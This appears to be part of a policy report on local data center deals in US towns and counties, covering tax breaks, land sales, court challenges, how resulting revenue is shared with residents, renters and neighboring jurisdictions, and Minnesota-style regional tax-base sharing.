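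A year earlier, Mayor Ted Neitzke had told WPR that a data center might cut residents' property taxes in half, and that any TIF district should be short because he was reluctant to bind another generation. The district the city created will last 20 years (The Daily Reporter, 2026). Homeowners won't get the tax cut until the city closes the district, which may not happen until the 2040s, so voters in April 2026 faced years of construction long before they would see the benefit.

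The new rule limits only subsidies, so a developer that pays for its own roads and pipes can still build without a public vote. The city will lose nothing under the rule if data center companies don't need TIF money, but if they do, the next project may go to a town that can promise the money without an election.

Both sides have gone to court. Gigafact's *Did Port Washington voters stop a $458 million data center project?* (2026) reports that business and trade groups are challenging the referendum, which a judge could strike down. Great Lakes Neighbors United's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that the existing district is unlawful. It disputes the city's case that the district meets the "but for" test, under which a city may use TIF only for development that would not otherwise happen. A victory for the residents could reopen the deal, which the referendum could not do.

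### DeForest

DeForest, Wisconsin, negotiated better terms than any of the three Wisconsin communities where data centers are now under construction, but it has no data center. In the draft agreement, the developer QTS guaranteed that its $12 billion project would have a taxable value of at least $1.2 billion for 15 years. The village expected this to bring local governments $12 million a year by 2031, about $1,000 for each of its 12,000 residents. It also expected the owner of a $400,000 house to save $1,772 a year in property tax, with no TIF district to delay the savings.

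QTS also offered $50 million for community infrastructure, including money for the local river, affordable housing and a solar project. It would have paid for the roads, pipes and power equipment the campus needed. It would also have bought any house within a quarter of a mile that the data center seriously harmed, for at least 110 percent of the house's assessed value. Even Shawn Haney, an opponent from the neighboring town of Vienna, told Wisconsin Watch that the village's staff had prepared well.

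QTS's project in DeForest, Wisconsin, collapsed three weeks after the village announced the agreement. Village staff had been meeting with the company since at least March 2025, seven months before the public heard about the proposal. In January 2026, Wisconsin Watch reported on secret talks in DeForest and other communities, and the next day village officials declared the project "no longer viable." The village board never voted on annexing the 1,600 acres from the town of Vienna, which would have required a supermajority.

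Secrecy was one of several problems. Many residents objected to any data center, false claims about the project's effects were circulating, and the annexation gave people in Vienna a separate reason to oppose it. "The politics got too loud too fast," said Bill Chang, the village administrator. The terms of the agreement got little attention, which is not surprising, since residents had only three weeks to consider them and seven months less than officials to think about the project.

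### Tucson and Pima County

Beale Infrastructure wanted to build a data center called Project Blue on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona. Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 in June 2025 to rezone the land and sell it. The developer also wanted Tucson to annex the site, which would have given the data center access to the city's water, and offered to pay for a pipeline to carry reclaimed wastewater there. Residents objected to the project's demand for water and power in a desert and to the nondisclosure agreements around it. In August, the city council voted unanimously against annexation, and the developer went back to the county.

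Beale then redesigned the project to use air cooling, which needs much less water, and continued working with the county. State regulators approved its power contract in December 2025. The county's agreement is among the weakest of the ten that FAS compared.

The city protected its water supply, which was its residents' main request. But it could no longer set conditions on a large data center just outside its boundary, and the county had already given up its best leverage by selling the land. If the two governments had negotiated together, the developer could not have used one to get around the other.

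### Fort Worth

Fort Worth, Texas, put off a decision on a tax break for Edged U.S. because council members wanted better terms. The company planned a $1.1 billion campus of two buildings and asked the city to halve its equipment tax for ten years, a saving of about $18.2 million. The city expected $34.9 million in revenue over the same period. Edged promised at least 50 jobs paying $73,000 or more and a cooling system that recirculates its liquid.

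Nearly 20 residents spoke against a tax break for a Fort Worth data center, citing noise and the project's long-term effects. Taylor Baird, whose firm PMB Capital backed the proposal, argued that an abatement would let the city enforce standards beyond its ordinances. The Real Deal's *Fort Worth delays tax incentives for $1B-plus data center after resident pushback* reports that Michael Crain, the council member for the area, moved to delay the vote to May 12, 2026, and proposed requiring annual reports and strict compliance with noise rules. Mayor Mattie Parker said the delay had more to do with the national debate about data centers than with the quality of this project.

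Baird's argument is fair in a Texas county with no zoning, but Fort Worth has zoning and can write noise rules without giving a tax break in return. If the $34.9 million is what remains after the tax break, the city would collect $53.1 million from the same project without the break. In that case, it should refuse the break if it thinks Edged is more than about 66 percent likely to build anyway.

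### What best explains the outcomes

The outcomes of these disputes have correlated more closely with timing than with any other factor. Officials who still had a decision to make when opposition peaked mostly refused or delayed the project. Projects have so far continued where officials had already rezoned the land, signed a contract or created a tax district.

| Place | Decision still open when opposition peaked | Result |
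|---|---|---|
| DeForest | Annexation | Village dropped the project |
| Frederick County | The agreement itself | Rejected |
| Tucson | Annexation | Refused; developer continued with the county |
| Fort Worth | Tax abatement | Delayed |
| Saline Township | Rezoning | Refused, then settled under a lawsuit |
| Lancaster | Little beyond the terms | Agreement signed |
| Festus | None by the time of the election | Agreement stands; lawsuit pending |
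| Port Washington | None on the existing tax district | Campus under construction; lawsuits pending |

This pattern exists partly because it is harder to cancel a contract than to decline one. It gives developers who expect opposition, and officials who want the project, a reason to get binding votes before the public is paying attention. The Festus council approved its agreement eight days before an election that removed half its members, and the result might well have been different if the council had waited two weeks.

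The size of a developer's offer explains little about which deals succeeded. DeForest and Frederick County had two of the most generous offers, and both deals failed. The data centers under construction in Beaver Dam, Mount Pleasant and Port Washington all use TIF districts, and Wisconsin Watch found that none of those agreements includes the range of payments and protections DeForest negotiated. But developers probably offer more where they expect opposition, so a simple comparison makes generous offers look less effective than they are. Beaver Dam's council also acted in 2024, before public opinion had turned, and QTS might have won DeForest's approval that year with the same offer or a smaller one.

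Secrecy angered people in Festus, DeForest and Tucson, but it doesn't predict which projects survive. Beaver Dam's officials were at least as secretive, and Meta is building there. Frederick County published the text of its agreement and invited comments, but the agreement still failed. Secrecy may matter mainly because it affects timing. Residents who learn of a project late either find that the important votes are over or arrive all at once for the one remaining, with no time to consider the terms.

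Distrust is harder to separate from the other explanations. It would explain why Wehner lost in Festus and why residents there gave so little weight to a promised $1.3 billion, since people who doubt that officials will enforce an agreement have little reason to value its terms. No one surveyed voters in these towns about trust, so the evidence comes from what residents said at meetings, which usually draw the angriest people.

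Opposition to data centers on any terms has probably become the most important reason that good offers fail. This explanation fits what officials told FAS, the 17 bans that voters approved in November, and the speed of the collapse in DeForest. But also in November, voters in Grove City and Janesville chose to decide case by case, and Port Washington's voters restricted the subsidies instead of the buildings.

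These eight cases are too few to show how often agreements succeed, and they are not a random sample. Reporters tend to write about fights, so a county that approves a data center after a quiet hearing gets little coverage. This makes conflict look more common than it is. A developer that drops a site before anyone hears about it also gets little coverage, which hides some failures.

### Agreements signed and promises kept

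A signed agreement also does not benefit anyone right away. In Festus, CRG had submitted no building plans or permit requests by mid-June 2026, according to Leader Publications' *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project*. Port Washington's homeowners are waiting for a tax district to close.

Most of these contracts are about a year old or less, and many of their main obligations begin only when a data center opens. Some early duties, such as paying for a water main or a fire station, are easy to check. Promises about noise, jobs and electricity will take several years of operation to judge. The first large test of Microsoft's older agreement in Mount Pleasant comes at the start of 2028, the deadline for the property value the company promised.

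## Who receives the money within and around the host community

A host community that gets a good deal from a developer still has to divide the money. Lower property taxes help property owners, and school spending helps families with children, but neither does much for a household kept awake by cooling fans. The next town or county may share some of the harms and have no claim on the revenue. Effingham County, Georgia, a county of about 75,000 people near Savannah, had to decide how to divide the money within weeks after the public learned that OpenAI planned a $20 billion campus there.

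### How Effingham County made its deal

Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, brokered the first meeting between OpenAI and the county's industrial development authority on October 30, 2025, according to The Current, a news outlet in coastal Georgia. The authority is an unelected public board, and its chief executive, Brandt Herndon, was under a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI until a week before the deal. Some elected commissioners and the school superintendent also knew about the talks and kept quiet, though they had signed nothing. One commissioner said they didn't want to scare OpenAI away. In April 2026, Herndon reportedly told a town hall that the authority was not actively considering a data center.

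The authority approved the deal at a meeting on July 21. It had emailed notice to seven people three business days earlier. Three delegates from OpenAI attended, but no members of the public. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026) points out that the site needed no rezoning, so residents had no earlier hearing at which to object.

OpenAI agreed to invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs in each of five phases. For 15 years, it will make payments in lieu of taxes equal to half the usual tax on its buildings and equipment. The county, the schools, the local health system and the authority will share these payments. Herndon expects them to total about $870 million, so the tax break is worth roughly the same amount. The arrangement also keeps the campus off the tax roll, which protects the schools' state aid.

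Late in the talks, OpenAI raised its promised community benefits from $20 million to $80 million. The $80 million is about 9 percent of what OpenAI saves through the abatement, and the memorandum the two sides signed does not include the promise.

### The land sale

The county's first windfall came from land. In August, officials said the authority had gained about $350 million by selling 1,440 acres to OpenAI's affiliate. The Current calculated that this would fund the county's schools for more than a year, or the county government for four years.

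In November, Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI paid $773M for Effingham land, records show* (2026) reported that the affiliate had paid a total of $773.6 million. The authority received about $346.5 million, or 45 percent, and residents had spent the fall arguing over how to divide that share. Another $406 million went to, or on behalf of, Savannah Industrial Development LLC, a private company involved in developing the industrial park.

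At about $537,000 an acre, this is the unearned increment that Mill and George wanted to tax, except that a private company got more than half of it. Some of the tax break may also have gone to the land's sellers through a higher sale price, because a buyer will pay more for land that comes with a 50% tax abatement for 15 years. The county would have had difficulty checking this, since OpenAI negotiated over the land and the taxes separately, and two officials told The Current that the county wasn't privy to the land talks.

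### The August plan

In August, the authority, the county and the school district announced a plan under which the authority would transfer $90 million over three years and stop collecting its own property tax for 15 years.

| Use of the authority's land money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Transfers to the county and schools, $30 million a year for 3 years | $90 million |
| The authority's own tax, about $8.6 million a year for 15 years | $129 million |
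| **Total pledged** | **$219 million** |
| **Left over from $346.5 million, before any interest** | **$127.5 million** |

The three bodies would each cut their tax rate by two mills, for a total of six. A mill is $1 of tax for every $1,000 of assessed value, and Georgia assesses property at 40 percent of its market value. The owner of a $300,000 home therefore pays tax on $120,000 and would save $720 a year.

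Officials were not always careful with the numbers. *Georgia County Official Says Data Center Will Cut Property Taxes* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that the county manager told residents the owner of a $350,000 house would save about $1,300, but a six-mill cut would save that owner $840. The land sale also didn't account for all of the school district's two-mill cut. The school board had already lowered its rate from 18.45 to 18.018 mills before the sale allowed it to go down to 16.45, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham School Board Cuts Millage Rate Again to 16.45 Mills* (2026).

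The authority then committed to much less than the plan called for. On August 31, its board approved $21 million for the county and $9 million for the schools, with up to $90 million available over three years. It gave up its own tax for 2026 only and will vote on the waiver again each year, according to Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026). The firm commitment was about $38.6 million, or 11 percent of the land money. Officials told several residents who tried to speak that the meeting did not allow public comment. County commissioners approved their part 4–1 the next day.

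At the same meeting, the board amended the deal to set OpenAI's rate at 32 mills, whatever rate other owners pay. The original deal tied OpenAI's payments to the 2026 tax rate, so a six-mill cut for homeowners would have reduced those payments by nearly a fifth for all 15 years.

The land money has to last until OpenAI's own payments grow. Jarrett reports that these will start in 2027 at $2.5 million for the county and $3.5 million for the schools, and reach $27 million and $39 million by 2032. The county and schools lose about $17 million a year from their rate cuts, which the 2032 payments would easily cover. But the transfers of land money stop after three years, and OpenAI doesn't expect to start building until 2028. If it builds late, the county and schools will have to raise their rates again or spend less.

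### Who the tax cut misses

Renters get nothing directly from the six-mill cut. A landlord who saves $720 can keep it, because rents depend mostly on what similar homes cost. The cut is worth about $25.8 million a year. If that money were divided equally among residents, each would get $344, and a renting family of three would get $1,032.

Companies benefit from the lower rate. Georgia Power, which introduced OpenAI to the county, paid $7 million in property tax there in 2025 and would save roughly $1.3 million a year if its bill fell in proportion to the rate. The county's longer-term plan, Project Zero, would abolish the county's own property tax only on owner-occupied homes, according to the authority's announcement, *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment* (2026). That would exclude both companies and renters.

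The people closest to the site have the strongest complaint. Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Land Sale Could Bring $38.6M in Effingham Tax Relief* reports that Jeanne Seaver told the authority her daughter had paid $480,000 for a house near the site and, since the announcement, had been offered less than $400,000. A six-mill tax cut would save the owner $1,152 a year, so an $80,000 loss would take about 70 years to recover. One low offer is weak evidence of what the house is worth, but even a loss a quarter that size would take 17 years to recover.

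Compensating near neighbors would be fairly cheap. If 200 households each lost $80,000, paying them in full would cost $16 million, less than 5 percent of the authority's land money. None of the three measures on August 31 included such a payment.

Homeowners in Rincon, the city nearest the site, will keep less of the cut. The city was not a party to the agreement, and that same summer it adopted a property tax of 2.323 mills, its first since 1998. On a $300,000 home, the city's tax offsets $279 of the $720 cut.

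### What happened after August

Control of the remaining money is still in dispute. At a workshop on August 29, the county manager stressed that the authority is independent of the elected commissioners, according to The Current's *OpenAI data center sparks intense debate at Effingham County meeting* (2026). Residents therefore can't vote out the people who hold the land money. Some critics want the authority to spend it on the county hospital and infrastructure, and to give up its property tax permanently.

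Ending the tax permanently looks affordable. After transferring the full $90 million, the authority would have about $256 million. A return of 3.4 percent a year would replace the $8.6 million tax without spending the principal, though inflation would slowly reduce the principal's value.

In November, county voters approved a property tax relief plan but rejected a $200 million sales tax renewal by 140 votes. The defeat put a new library and public safety buildings on hold, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County SPLOST Defeat Leaves $200 Million in Projects Unfunded* (2026). The authority has enough money to pay for all of them, but its attorney has said it "can't simply donate" the money and needs an agreement that gives it something in return.

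Voters also unseated Bill Hitchens, a state representative who had urged the tax cut, while two Republican county commissioners kept their seats (Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Rejects SPLOST, Approves Property Tax Relief* (2026)). It is hard to tell from these results what voters thought of the data center or the tax plan.

The deal isn't secure yet. The commissioners have postponed a decision on the site plan, and the authority probably has to take back title to the land, though not control of it, before OpenAI can get its abatement. In a lawsuit filed in September, the plaintiffs asked a judge to void key parts of the deal (Lee, *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center*, 2026). In October, they asked for a ruling without a trial, accusing the authority of breaking open-meetings and public-records laws (Effingham Herald, *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge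 to Void Land Deal*, 2026). If they win, the county could have to work out how to return money it has already used to cut taxes.

### Sand Springs and Osage County

In Effingham County, the main taxing bodies negotiated together, but in Oklahoma, the city of Sand Springs annexed land in Osage County for a Google data center and negotiated its own tax agreement and contributions to community projects.

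Steve Talburt, an Osage County commissioner, told Hoplamazian in *Want an animal shelter?* that Google offered the county a few hundred thousand dollars a year as a payment in lieu of taxes, then cut the county out of the tax agreement when he and the other commissioners pushed back. A contractor for Google later offered extra money for county schools or infrastructure, which Talburt turned down. A volunteer fire department also rejected $250,000, which was more than its annual budget.

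According to Talburt, the county overestimated its bargaining position. The city had annexed the site and could make a deal without the county, so the commissioners had little to withhold. Google bypassed the reluctant county by dealing with the city. The developer in Tucson did the reverse, returning to the county when the city was reluctant.

The county's residents may do better in court. The Protect Sand Springs Alliance is asking a judge to void the annexation, arguing that it served no municipal purpose and broke state law, according to OK Energy Today's *Non-profit sues to stop Sand Springs data center project* (2026). If the group wins, Sand Springs would lose the power that let it negotiate alone.

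A neighboring government can also receive money without any formal claim to it. Saline Township, Michigan, got about $14 million when it settled a lawsuit by the data center's developer. The nearby city of Saline then got $10 million for its recreation center from OpenAI, Oracle and other companies, after its mayor had given Oracle and the developers lunch and a tour of the building. With gifts like this, the companies decide which neighbors receive money and how much.

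### Ways of dividing the money

| Method | Who gains | Who decides | How easily someone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tax rate | Property owners, in proportion to property value | Elected boards, usually every year | Easily in law; a tax increase is unpopular |
| Schools and services | People who use them, including renters | Elected boards, through the budget | Hard for buildings; easier for programs |
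| Foundation or community fund | Groups and projects that the fund chooses | Often an appointed board or the company | Hard for voters, unless they control the board |
| Buyouts and compensation | The nearest owners; tenants only if the terms include them | Whoever negotiates the contract | Almost impossible after payment |
| Equal payments to households | Every eligible household, including renters | A government or the company | Easy to stop if yearly; almost impossible to take back |

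Tax rate cuts are popular with officials partly because every homeowner can see them on a bill. Grieve reports in *Trump Says AI Data Centers Make Towns ‘Rich.’* that Quincy, a rural town in Washington, has cut property taxes by about 70 percent over two decades, mostly because of data centers. The town also built schools and a water treatment plant, so a town with enough revenue and few people can both cut taxes and pay for public projects.

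Hermiston, Oregon, has spent on services instead of cutting residents' property taxes. It used money from Amazon to help rebuild its city hall for $10 million after a fire, and it has put $5 million into its public safety center and $3 million into its library. Renters can use all of these buildings. Buildings also suit uncertain revenue better than a rate cut does, because a town keeps them even if it loses its data center.

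Renters have the most to lose where construction is large relative to the town. Ellendale, North Dakota, has 1,100 residents and about 2,600 construction workers. Hoplamazian reports that some rents there have doubled and pushed families out. The town plans to spend its new revenue on a senior center, an ambulance hall and its downtown, which will not help families who have already left. Residents do save on their energy bills, and the developer is helping to finance new housing.

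A foundation can pay for things that no local government provides, but voters have less say over its decisions. OpenAI says residents will help shape how it spends the $80 million in Effingham County, and it plans to record its commitments in a "Georgia Community Compact." Until the compact is signed, OpenAI can change those commitments more easily than it could under a contract.

Buyouts, like those the developer offered in Festus, go to the people a rate cut helps least. They work best for owners who want to leave. People who want to stay need a quieter data center or a yearly payment for putting up with it.

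### Payments to households

Direct payments from data center companies are still mostly offers. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint has offered each household $10,000 if it can build a data center for Amazon, Hoplamazian reports, which would total $40 million for 4,000 households. The offer matches the median amount that opponents named in the National Security Institute's survey, but some residents have called it a bribe. The money would pay people for approving the project, regardless of how much it harms them.

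Hoplamazian also reports that teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, got $50,000 bonuses from Meta. The bonuses went to school employees, not residents in general, so they belong with school spending in the table.

Older industries have funded regular payments to local households. Sherman County, Oregon, has used wind farm revenue to pay resident households $590 a year. The amount is small, but renters get as much as homeowners.

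Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, reducing the dividend to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. A yearly payment therefore depends on politicians even when residents have come to expect it, though cutting one angers many people at once.

Dividing the Effingham authority's $346.5 million equally would have given each resident a one-time payment of $4,620. A family of three would have received $13,860, compared with $2,160 over three years for the owner of a $300,000 home. These payments would have left nothing for roads or schools, and the authority, which "can't simply donate" to the county, probably couldn't pay residents directly either.

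### Sharing the tax base across a region

None of these methods helps people on the wrong side of a boundary. Minnesota has dealt with that problem in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area under a law it passed in 1971. Each community puts 40 percent of the growth in its commercial and industrial tax base since that year into a regional pool. The pool then goes back to all the communities, with more for those that have less property value per resident:

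Community's weight = population × (regional average value per person ÷ community's value per person)

A community's share of the pool is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. Suppose a region has three towns, and a data center adds $1 billion of taxable value to one of them. The host keeps $600 million of that value and contributes $400 million to the pool. If every town taxes property at 1 percent, they divide the $10 million of new tax as follows.

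| Town | Population | Value per person, with the data center | Share of the pool | New tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 10,000 | $200,000 | 14% | $6.6 million |
| First neighbor | 10,000 | $100,000 | 29% | $1.1 million |
| Second neighbor | 20,000 | $100,000 | 57% | $2.3 million |

The host still gets about two-thirds of the money, which should be enough to make most projects worthwhile for it. Its neighbors get a share without having to negotiate. Under a rule like this, Google could not have decided whether Osage County got a share. Towns also have less reason to outbid each other, because the town that loses the project still gets some of the money.

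Tax breaks can undermine tax-base sharing. If the host in the example abated the whole tax and the property dropped out of the pool, the neighbors would lose $3.4 million a year because of a decision they had no part in. To prevent this, a sharing law would need to count abated property at its full value and include payments in lieu of taxes, such as OpenAI's. Minnesota generally doesn't tax business equipment, so its pool would get a share of the value of a data center's buildings but not of its servers.

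A regional pool also covers a much smaller area than an electric grid, so it can't repay everyone whose power bills rise. The formula depends on population and property wealth, not on harm, so a household next to a data center's cooling fans would still have to get compensation from the host town or the developer.
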